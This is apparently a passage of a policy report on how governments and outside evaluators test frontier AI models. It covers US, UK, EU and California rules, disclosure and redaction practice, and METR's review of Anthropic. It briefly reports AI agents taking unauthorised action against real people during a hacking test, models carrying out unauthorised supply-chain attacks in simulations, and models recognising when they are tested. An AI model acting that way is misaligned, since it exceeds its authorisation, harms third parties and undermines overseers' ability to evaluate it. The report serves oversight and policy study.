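Testing also exposes the government to the hazards that developers face. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking test. The institute later examined why one of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a *supply-chain attack* (tampering with software or services that other people rely on). AISI has since tightened security in its test environment. A developer that hands over a model without safeguards therefore has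 good reason to ask how the government will contain it.

### What the public sees

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, but few of the results are public. In late 2024, the American and British institutes published joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. But since the American institute became CAISI in June 2025, all the model assessments in NIST's list of CAISI announcements have been of Chinese models, with scores for American models included for comparison.

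In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented Executive Order 14409. CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models the following month, so the pause either was short or did not cover them.

Britain's AISI publishes more about its partners' models. It has released evaluations of the hacking abilities of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The voluntary arrangement evidently doesn't prevent AISI from publishing unflattering results. Still, an institute that depends on companies for access has a reason to avoid offending them, and outsiders can't tell what it chose to leave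 out.

### Models that anyone can download

A government needs no agreement to test a model whose weights are public. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), evaluators downloaded the Chinese company's model from Hugging Face and ran it on CAISI's own cloud servers. Z.ai therefore never received the test questions, which avoids one of the main problems with keeping a benchmark secret. But evaluators who run a model themselves can set it up badly and get a score that is too low. To check for this, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published results.

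CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as one from February 2026. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that asked it to develop a working attack without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models. CAISI points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards, so these tests show only how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts.

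Independent testing can also correct a developer's account of its own model. DeepSeek's published results put its V4 Pro model roughly level with American models that were two months old. CAISI (2026) found the model was about eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it couldn't pick ones DeepSeek did badly on. They included PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language. DeepSeek's model scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

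On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so a 460-point gap multiplies them by about 12.5. On a task that GPT-5.5 would solve half the time, DeepSeek's model would succeed about 7% of the time. However, DeepSeek's model cost less to run than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks.

### A joint test of Kimi K3

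In July 2026, the American and British institutes jointly tested another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, leaving a few days to prepare before the weights were due.

The two main tests were ExploitBench and "The Last Ones". ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines. It would take a human expert about 20 hours.

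| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench attacks that could run any code on the target | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind the leading models, but it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The two best models did so in six and seven. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% interval for Kimi K3's success rate is from under 1% to about 45%. Still, the success showed that the model can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once it has initial access. Real targets would usually be harder, because the test network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did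 not stop it from attempting any of this.

The institutes could run only a selection of tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. Their comparison relied partly on developers' cooperation, because the institutes tested the closed American models with system-level safeguards, such as filters, turned off. Agreements with developers therefore also help governments judge foreign models, by giving them a better basis for comparison.

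Testing an open-weight model can give defenders a warning, but nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. The developer decides whether to delay their release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and then in August held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls.

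### Executive Order 14409, section by section

The CAISI agreements cover several kinds of risk. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 set up a second voluntary scheme that focuses on hacking (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

**Section 1** states the policy: to improve security by working with companies while avoiding "overly burdensome regulation".

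Section 2 covers defence and gives agencies 30 days for most of their tasks. These include protecting government networks and helping organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, which can include the most capable AI models where appropriate. The Treasury must also form a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

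Section 3 creates the testing scheme. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, decides whether a model meets that threshold. The director must consult other officials but doesn't need their consent.

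Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early. Government access lasts for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to those partners, and is subject to rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and how the government may use the model.

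Suppose Tarn, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 March 2027 and to the public two weeks later. If Tarn takes part, the government could have access as early as 30 January, but Tarn could also give it only ten days, since 30 days is the maximum. The order doesn't let officials postpone either release, even if the tests go badly.

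The last part of Section 3 rules out using that section to create a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. It does not guarantee that the government will never block a model, because Section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, and Congress could add new ones, as several bills propose. Section 5 also prevents developers from using the order to sue the government. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

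That same month, the government went beyond voluntary testing. It allowed only citizens to use two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company suspended Fable 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such steps affect companies' compliance. A developer that knows the government can impose such restrictions may find it harder to decline a voluntary test.

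### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August 2026 deadline but did not publish it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details. Although the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the framework itself is unclassified and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

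Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended meetings about it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that companies submit models under agreed security terms, and that one clause rules out reading the framework as restricting open models after their release.

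The exclusion leaves a large gap. The order would not cover Kimi K3, or an American model with downloadable weights, however good the model was at hacking. The order could hardly have gotten Chinese companies to cooperate, but it didn't have to exclude open models from American companies. Agencies can still test open models after release, as CAISI does.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that the companies that saw the final text could not keep, scan or photograph it, so they are essentially relying on memory. The final version also had no process for companies to report incidents publicly, although OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier.

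In early September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies for the documents. The government soon handed over 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The White House's cyber office later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was apparently still unpublished in early December 2026.

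### One agency as author and judge

The NSA's director has a leading role in developing the benchmark and also decides which models exceed the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this concentrates authority and leaves no outside expert able to catch mistakes. If the benchmark missed an important kind of attack, for example, the NSA could wrongly conclude that a model was below the threshold, and nobody outside government would know enough to object. The order also sets no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, although early access to a powerful model could be a commercial advantage.

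The federation proposes two remedies. First, federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, would act as independent assessors, while government agencies would keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Second, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA.

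Publishing the criteria would take little effort and would not reveal any test questions. The first remedy would help less than it seems to, because the centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be independent of the companies but not of the government. They could still catch technical errors, but this would add some time to a process that lasts at most 30 days.

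An agency has good reasons to keep the test itself secret. Published tasks could end up in models' training data. They might also show foreign governments which attacks the agency worries about or knows how to carry out. A developer that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it.

These arguments don't justify hiding everything else. PortBench is private too, but CAISI publishes what the test measures, the scores and their uncertainty. The White House could likewise publish the framework's rules on how long access lasts, who may use the model and how a company can challenge a designation. Unless it does, a developer outside the select group can't prepare, and the public can't judge whether officials treat companies equally.

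The NSA's influence may also extend beyond the framework. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* on the agency's efforts to slow AI work that involves encryption, and compares them to "a secret regulatory regime".

### What the AI Office can demand

In the EU, access depends less on a provider's consent. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the AI Office can require any provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the office, issues a formal alert about systemic risk. The office can appoint experts from the panel to carry out the evaluation.

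The office can demand access through an API (the interface that lets one program use another) or by other technical means. Christoph notes that this includes source code. A provider that refuses could be fined. It is less clear whether the office could insist on a version with the filters off, which American developers often supply voluntarily. A provider might argue that it only has to give access to the model it sells. The office could reply that it can't assess dangerous capabilities if filters are designed to hide them.

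If the evaluation finds a breach of the rules or a serious systemic risk, Article 93 lets the office require the provider to comply, reduce the risk, restrict the model or take it off the market. Before demanding access or ordering changes, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the European Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

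| | CAISI agreements | Order 14409 | UK AISI's arrangements | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer refuse? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not without risking a fine |
| When does testing happen? | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Before and after release | Mostly after release, once the office has grounds |
| Can the tester order changes? | No | No | No | Yes |
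| Are results public? | Seldom for American models | No published results | Often | No established practice yet |

The AI Office has stronger powers but will often use them later. The Act mainly covers models on the EU market, so a compulsory evaluation may begin after people have started using the model. A voluntary test before release can find a problem when it is easier to fix, but the developer must be willing to fix it.

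The AI Office also needs people who can run the tests. Christoph wrote in May that its unit for models with systemic risk was small and that there were few qualified independent evaluators. He cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. CAISI and UK AISI have years of testing experience, which the AI Office would have to develop or get from others.

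The Commission does not appear to have announced a compulsory evaluation or an order under these articles in the four months since August. That is weak evidence about how it will use them, because officials have said they prefer to start with technical discussions, which usually leave no public record. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened its first formal proceedings within months of the main duties taking effect, but none led to a fine in the first year.

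## Reporting results to the public and to regulators

Officials and members of the public who have not tested a model have to judge it from the developer's account. A score alone, such as 12% on a biology test, is almost useless for this. Readers need to know which version of the model was tested and with which safeguards, what the tasks were, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, how they marked the answers and how uncertain the score is. They also need the threshold that the developer set beforehand and some examples of what the model did, because a summary can look sound even when the test was flawed.

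Staff surveys illustrate how much such details matter. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds to a survey that seemed to show that AI had a very large effect on Anthropic's staff. The essay asks what the question was and how long people spent answering it, and suggests that Anthropic say so if it doesn't think the survey means much.

A developer can also withhold evidence without redacting any text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found no redactions in Anthropic's February risk report that the company had asked METR to comment on. But Anthropic's argument relied heavily on material that readers couldn't see, including its own test suites and the full results of a staff survey.

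### The Code's Framework and Model Report

Providers that follow the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice write two documents. The *Safety and Security Framework* sets out how the company assesses and reduces risk in general, including its risk tiers and who is responsible for what. The *Model Report* applies that method to one model.

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a provider must use its Model Report to justify its decision to go ahead with the model and to state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include the results of all relevant evaluations and explain how its testers ran and scored them. For each evaluation, it must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. The samples must be random because the provider could otherwise choose flattering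 ones.

The provider must finish its Framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the EU market, and give the AI Office access within five business days of finishing it. The Model Report is due by the day the model goes on the market, though a provider acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim version first. The provider generally has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

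The AI Office sees both documents in full, except where national security law requires a provider to redact the Model Report. An American developer might have to redact results from the classified tests under Executive Order 14409. Signatories publish summaries for the public only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

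The Code has no penalties of its own. But a misleading Model Report would undermine the provider's claim to comply with the AI Act, and the Commission can fine a company that gives it incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request.

### SB 53's published documents

California's law relies much more on the public to read what developers report. A large developer must publish a transparency report, including summaries of its risk assessments, before or when it deploys a new model. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) also requires the developer to disclose how much outside evaluators took part. It doesn't require the tasks, the number of attempts or any sample answers, so a very short summary might comply.

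A developer may make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe, as far as it safely can, the nature of the redactions and the reasons for them, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The statute gives the state no routine right to see that text, so California's Attorney General would probably have to demand it in an investigation or a lawsuit.

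The developer sends the summaries about internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request.

SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators amended the bill to add that exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

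The two sets of deadlines can differ. Suppose that Tarn, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, has signed the Code and gives its new model to a group of American banks on 1 March 2027, two weeks before releasing it to everyone else. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Tarn's Californian report would therefore probably be due on 1 March, and its European report only when the model reaches the EU.

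### System cards

A *system card* is a developer's description of a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards, usually published on the day of release. Developers started publishing system cards voluntarily and still decide most of what goes in them. SB 53 now requires some of this information in a transparency report, which a developer may include in its system card. The law's ban on misleading statements also covers anything else in the card about catastrophic risk.

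| | Code of Practice | SB 53 | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees it | AI Office in full; the public sometimes gets a summary | Everyone, apart from the summaries on internal use | Everyone |
| When it is due | Model Report by release in the EU, or up to 15 business days later | Transparency report by deployment | No deadline; usually at release |
| Detail about tests | Methods, results and random samples | Summaries of assessments and results | Developer's choice |
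| What may be redacted | Only what national security law requires, in the AI Office's copy of the Model Report | Trade secrets and security matters, with an explanation | Anything the law doesn't require |
| If it is false | Possible fine under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers | SB 53's ban and general laws may apply |

A company can prepare for both sets of rules with one document. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the Code, but also on SB 53 and existing company policies.

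### The public record on Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports in addition to system cards. The August 2026 report covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls only "Model 2".

| Subject | What the public can see | What others can see |
|---|---|---|
| Case that misalignment risk is under control | Eight numbered claims and a list of limitations, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes | METR and others saw unredacted text |
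| Monitoring of internal use | A detailed appendix, including its weaknesses | California gets summaries of any internal-use risk assessments |
| How much AI speeds up research | A statement that the factor is below 2 | METR saw the estimate and the doubts about it |
| Outside review | METR's reviews of two sections | Anthropic saw the drafts |
| Random samples from each evaluation | No duty to publish them | The AI Office, if Mythos 5 is on the EU market |
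| Model 2 | Some of the risk assessment, but not the model's name | METR saw data on unreleased models |

Anthropic did more than it had to on Model 2. SB 53 requires a transparency report, and the Code requires a Model Report, only when a company makes a model available to outsiders, so a company can use a powerful model internally for months without publishing either.

The most important gap between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report concerned how much AI accelerates research. In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, where the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added a statement that the public version left out: "it seems plausible we do exceed this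 factor of 2 overall".

METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its review, METR still agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. Under SB 53, the Attorney General would struggle to argue that the August statement was false, because it matched the central estimate. It would be easier to argue that the statement was misleading, but Anthropic could respond that it wrote in good faith and that its estimate was reasonable.

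### When the Code requires outside evaluators

Signatories to the Code also commit to using independent evaluators for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a provider can skip this evaluation if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if the provider can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

The first exception depends partly on benchmark scores, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The new model can score at most negligibly higher than the reference model. The exception should therefore mostly help developers behind the frontier, since a company with the most capable model yet has no equally capable safe model to compare it with.

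The second exception is a concern because there are few such evaluators. The Code's example of a reasonable effort to find them is a public call open for 20 business days. If nobody suitable comes forward, the provider can proceed, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Even when external evaluators are allowed to test a model, they often receive limited access to it, limited information and little time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The Code gives examples of what evaluators might need, such as the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. But it calls only for "appropriate" access, and Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice.

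### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside review so far was voluntary. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

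Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. To explain the 1.4 figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

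METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher estimate in informal polls, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The two figures can be consistent. If half of a project's time goes to work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half goes to waiting for training runs that take as long as ever, the project takes 0.5/12 + 0.5, or about 54%, of its former time. That makes it only about 1.8 times faster overall. Even if AI made the first half instant, the project would be only twice as fast.

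Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of METR's best evidence. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it used this right to publish a table of what it could and could not discuss. The redacted items include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks that might slow research. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled the matter.

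Two weeks earlier, METR had published a review on different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but redacted nothing. The review was based solely on Anthropic's internal report. An evaluator with deeper access learns more that the company will want to keep secret.

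An evaluator's access also depends on the company's goodwill. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

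### Secrecy and the alternatives to publication

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping safety evidence private: some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. The first reason is persuasive for something like the transcript of a successful bioweapons test. Evidence about research speed is a harder case. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other labs how to speed up their research. That would hurt Anthropic's business and perhaps safety, and outsiders can't tell which concern led to a given redaction.

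Confidential filing lets a regulator read what the public can't. The Code's Model Report is the strongest version, because the AI Office gets the test results, whereas California's emergency office gets only summaries of the assessments on internal use. The usefulness of either filing depends on the people who read it, and the AI Office's unit for these models is small.

Publishing a summary takes less work and reaches everyone. The August risk report shows how this can go wrong, since a company can easily lose the doubts when it shortens its own text. As a modest fix, an outside reviewer could read both versions and confirm that the summary is fair.

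Anthropic now favours trusted reviewers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and that the company can still require some redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to use independent auditors or evaluators.

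Reviewers create a security risk because they give attackers another place to look for secrets. METR reports on its *Updates* page that attackers stole one of its keys for accessing public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) examines technical safeguards for remote evaluations, meant to protect the evaluators and the developer's data.

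All of these arrangements except a regulator's formal demand leave the company with a say in who sees what. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting METR's report at all. He backs a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest. Congress wouldn't need the company's consent, and members could read the evidence in private before deciding how much of it to publish.

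## How voluntary guidance gains legal force

NIST's testing guides are voluntary, but they can affect the outcome of a legal dispute if a legislature, a buyer or a court uses them to decide what a developer should have done. Executive Order 14110 was an attempt to give the guides legal force by requiring companies to report red-teaming results based on them. The remaining ways to do so differ greatly in how much force they add.

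### California's references to standards

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a large developer to describe in its safety framework how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The statute doesn't name a standard or require developers to adopt one. A developer might meet this requirement by writing that it has read NIST's guides and prefers its own methods.

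But large developers must comply with their own published frameworks, so a developer can make outside guidance binding on itself by promising to follow it. If Tarn, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, wrote in its framework that it "follows NIST AI 800-2" and then released a model without estimating the uncertainty of its scores, California's Attorney General could sue. To reduce that risk, Tarn's lawyers will probably prefer a weaker statement, such as that it "takes NIST's guidance into account".

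SB 53 could make federal guidance on incident reporting enforceable against developers that opt in to it. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow that document instead of California's reporting rules. Meeting the document's standards counts as complying with the state's rules, and failing to meet them "shall constitute a violation of this chapter".

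California does not appear to have designated a document yet. The federal key practices on AI incidents, published in October 2026, are an obvious candidate because they ask developers to notify the government. But the state could designate them only if they were about as strict as its own 15-day and 24-hour deadlines.

### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

A *safe harbour* protects a company from liability if it has done certain things. Texas has one in the AI statute that took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute bans several intentional abuses, such as developing a system to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a court may not hold a defendant liable if it discovered its violation through any of these:

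- feedback from a developer, a deployer or someone else who believes there was a violation
- testing, including adversarial testing or red-teaming
- following guidelines set by state agencies
- an internal review, provided that the defendant substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk framework

The profile is a companion to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks across an organisation. Under this Texas clause, a company that finds a violation by red-teaming is protected even if it has never read the profile, but following the profile gives no protection if the company never discovers its violation.

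The clause also doesn't expressly require the company to fix what it finds. The statute bars the Attorney General from suing a company that corrects a violation within 60 days of receiving notice, so the safe harbour mainly helps companies that don't fix violations in that time. A judge might be reluctant to excuse a developer that found a serious fault by red-teaming and didn't fix it. Few honest developers are likely to need the safe harbour, since most of the bans require bad intent.

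Colorado's 2024 AI Act had a stricter version. According to the insurance reference publisher IRMI, a company had to discover *and cure* the violation through feedback, an internal review, or red-teaming as NIST defines or uses the term. It also had to otherwise comply with the latest NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, or with an accepted equivalent.

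Colorado has since abandoned this approach. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. From January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires developers of systems that help make decisions such as who gets a job or a loan to tell their business customers about intended uses and known limitations. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that the legislature removed the duty of reasonable care, the compulsory risk-management programme and the affirmative defences. A company that had adopted the NIST framework only for the defence therefore no longer needs it for that purpose, because the duties it defended against are gone.

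### Government purchasing and contracts

The US government can also use guidance when it decides what to buy. In March 2026, CAISI signed a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA) covering AI on the USAi platform. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the work includes guidelines for assessing systems before deployment and tools for measuring how well they perform afterwards.

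Bordoloi (2026) reports in *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* that more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year. A developer could reasonably care more about a benchmark that influences some 40 federal customers than about a guide that only recommends benchmarking.

Any actual duties are in the contracts. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft of a standard contract clause, would have required contractors to supply, on request, "system documentation consistent with NIST AI Risk Management Framework guidelines". A contractor that refused would have breached its contract, even though the framework is voluntary. The draft would also have let the government test the system at any time with its own undisclosed benchmarks, and suspend use of the system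 until the contractor fixed any problems.

GSA rewrote the clause after companies objected. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June version covered only large language models that process government data. That version defined four roles in line with NIST's framework, from the developer that trains a model to the company that delivers the finished service. It required the main contractor to pass specific duties down to each. A developer that had never dealt with GSA could therefore take on duties because a customer resold its model to the government.

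The final GSA clause was a "regulation deviation", which let officials use it before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on 19 October with some of the changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some of the earlier commenters were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The March wording on NIST or on testing may not have survived, so contractors need to work from the October text.

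Purchasing terms can also weaken safeguards. Under the March draft, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the company's discretionary policies. A government buyer puts its own priorities into a contract, which may conflict with what its testing experts recommend.

### Lawsuits over carelessness and false claims

In an American negligence suit, the injured person has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Courts can consider official guidance and industry custom as evidence of what reasonable care required, but neither is decisive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having reliable radios to receive storm warnings, even though most of the industry didn't have them either. A court could likewise consider whether an AI developer followed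 a NIST guide, but that alone would not decide the case.

The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that the voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409 could become a benchmark of this kind, because voluntary frameworks that many companies join "have a tendency to harden into de facto standards of care". Companies that stay out could then have to explain why they did not join.

Suppose criminals use Tarn's model to break into a bank, after Tarn tried each hacking task only once and concluded that the model was harmless. The bank's lawyers could cite NIST AI 800-2 on the uncertainty of scores. Tarn could reply that the guide is a draft and treats repeated runs partly as a question of cost. Even if the bank won that argument, it would still have to show that more testing would have led Tarn to prevent the attack. No court appears to have judged a frontier developer's testing against NIST guidance yet,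 so nobody knows how much weight a court would give it.

Cases are easier to bring under consumer-protection law, because the state only has to compare what a company claimed with what it did. Texas's Deceptive Trade Practices Act bans "false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices". In September 2024, the state's Attorney General used it against Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarised hospital patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the Attorney General considered probably inaccurate. In the settlement, Pieces agreed that if it used such figures in advertising, it would explain what they meant and how it calculated them.

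The case didn't depend on any official testing guide, but a company can easily make one relevant by claiming to follow it. If Tarn advertises that it tested a model "in accordance with NIST guidance", a prosecutor can compare its testing with each practice in that guidance. Companies that say nothing about their methods avoid this risk, which is one reason laws such as SB 53 require some disclosure.

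### What signing the EU Code does

Article 55 of the EU AI Act lets providers use the Code of Practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard is available. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code adequate for this purpose in August 2025.

For providers that sign the Code, the Commission has said it will focus on whether they keep their commitments. It also takes those commitments into account when setting fines. But according to the Code, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The AI Office can still investigate signatories, and signing offers little protection to a provider that doesn't keep its commitments.

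A provider that doesn't sign the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that the provider compare its measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. Meta is free not to sign, but the AI Office can still use the Code as a reference when it examines Meta's methods. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

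A *harmonised standard* gives a provider more protection. The Commission asks a European standards body to write the standard and, if it is satisfactory, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the duties the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. This is called a *presumption of conformity*.

| | Provider signs the Code | Provider uses its own method | Provider follows a harmonised standard |
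|---|---|---|---|
| What it must show | That it has carried out the Code's commitments | That its method is an adequate alternative | That it has followed the standard |
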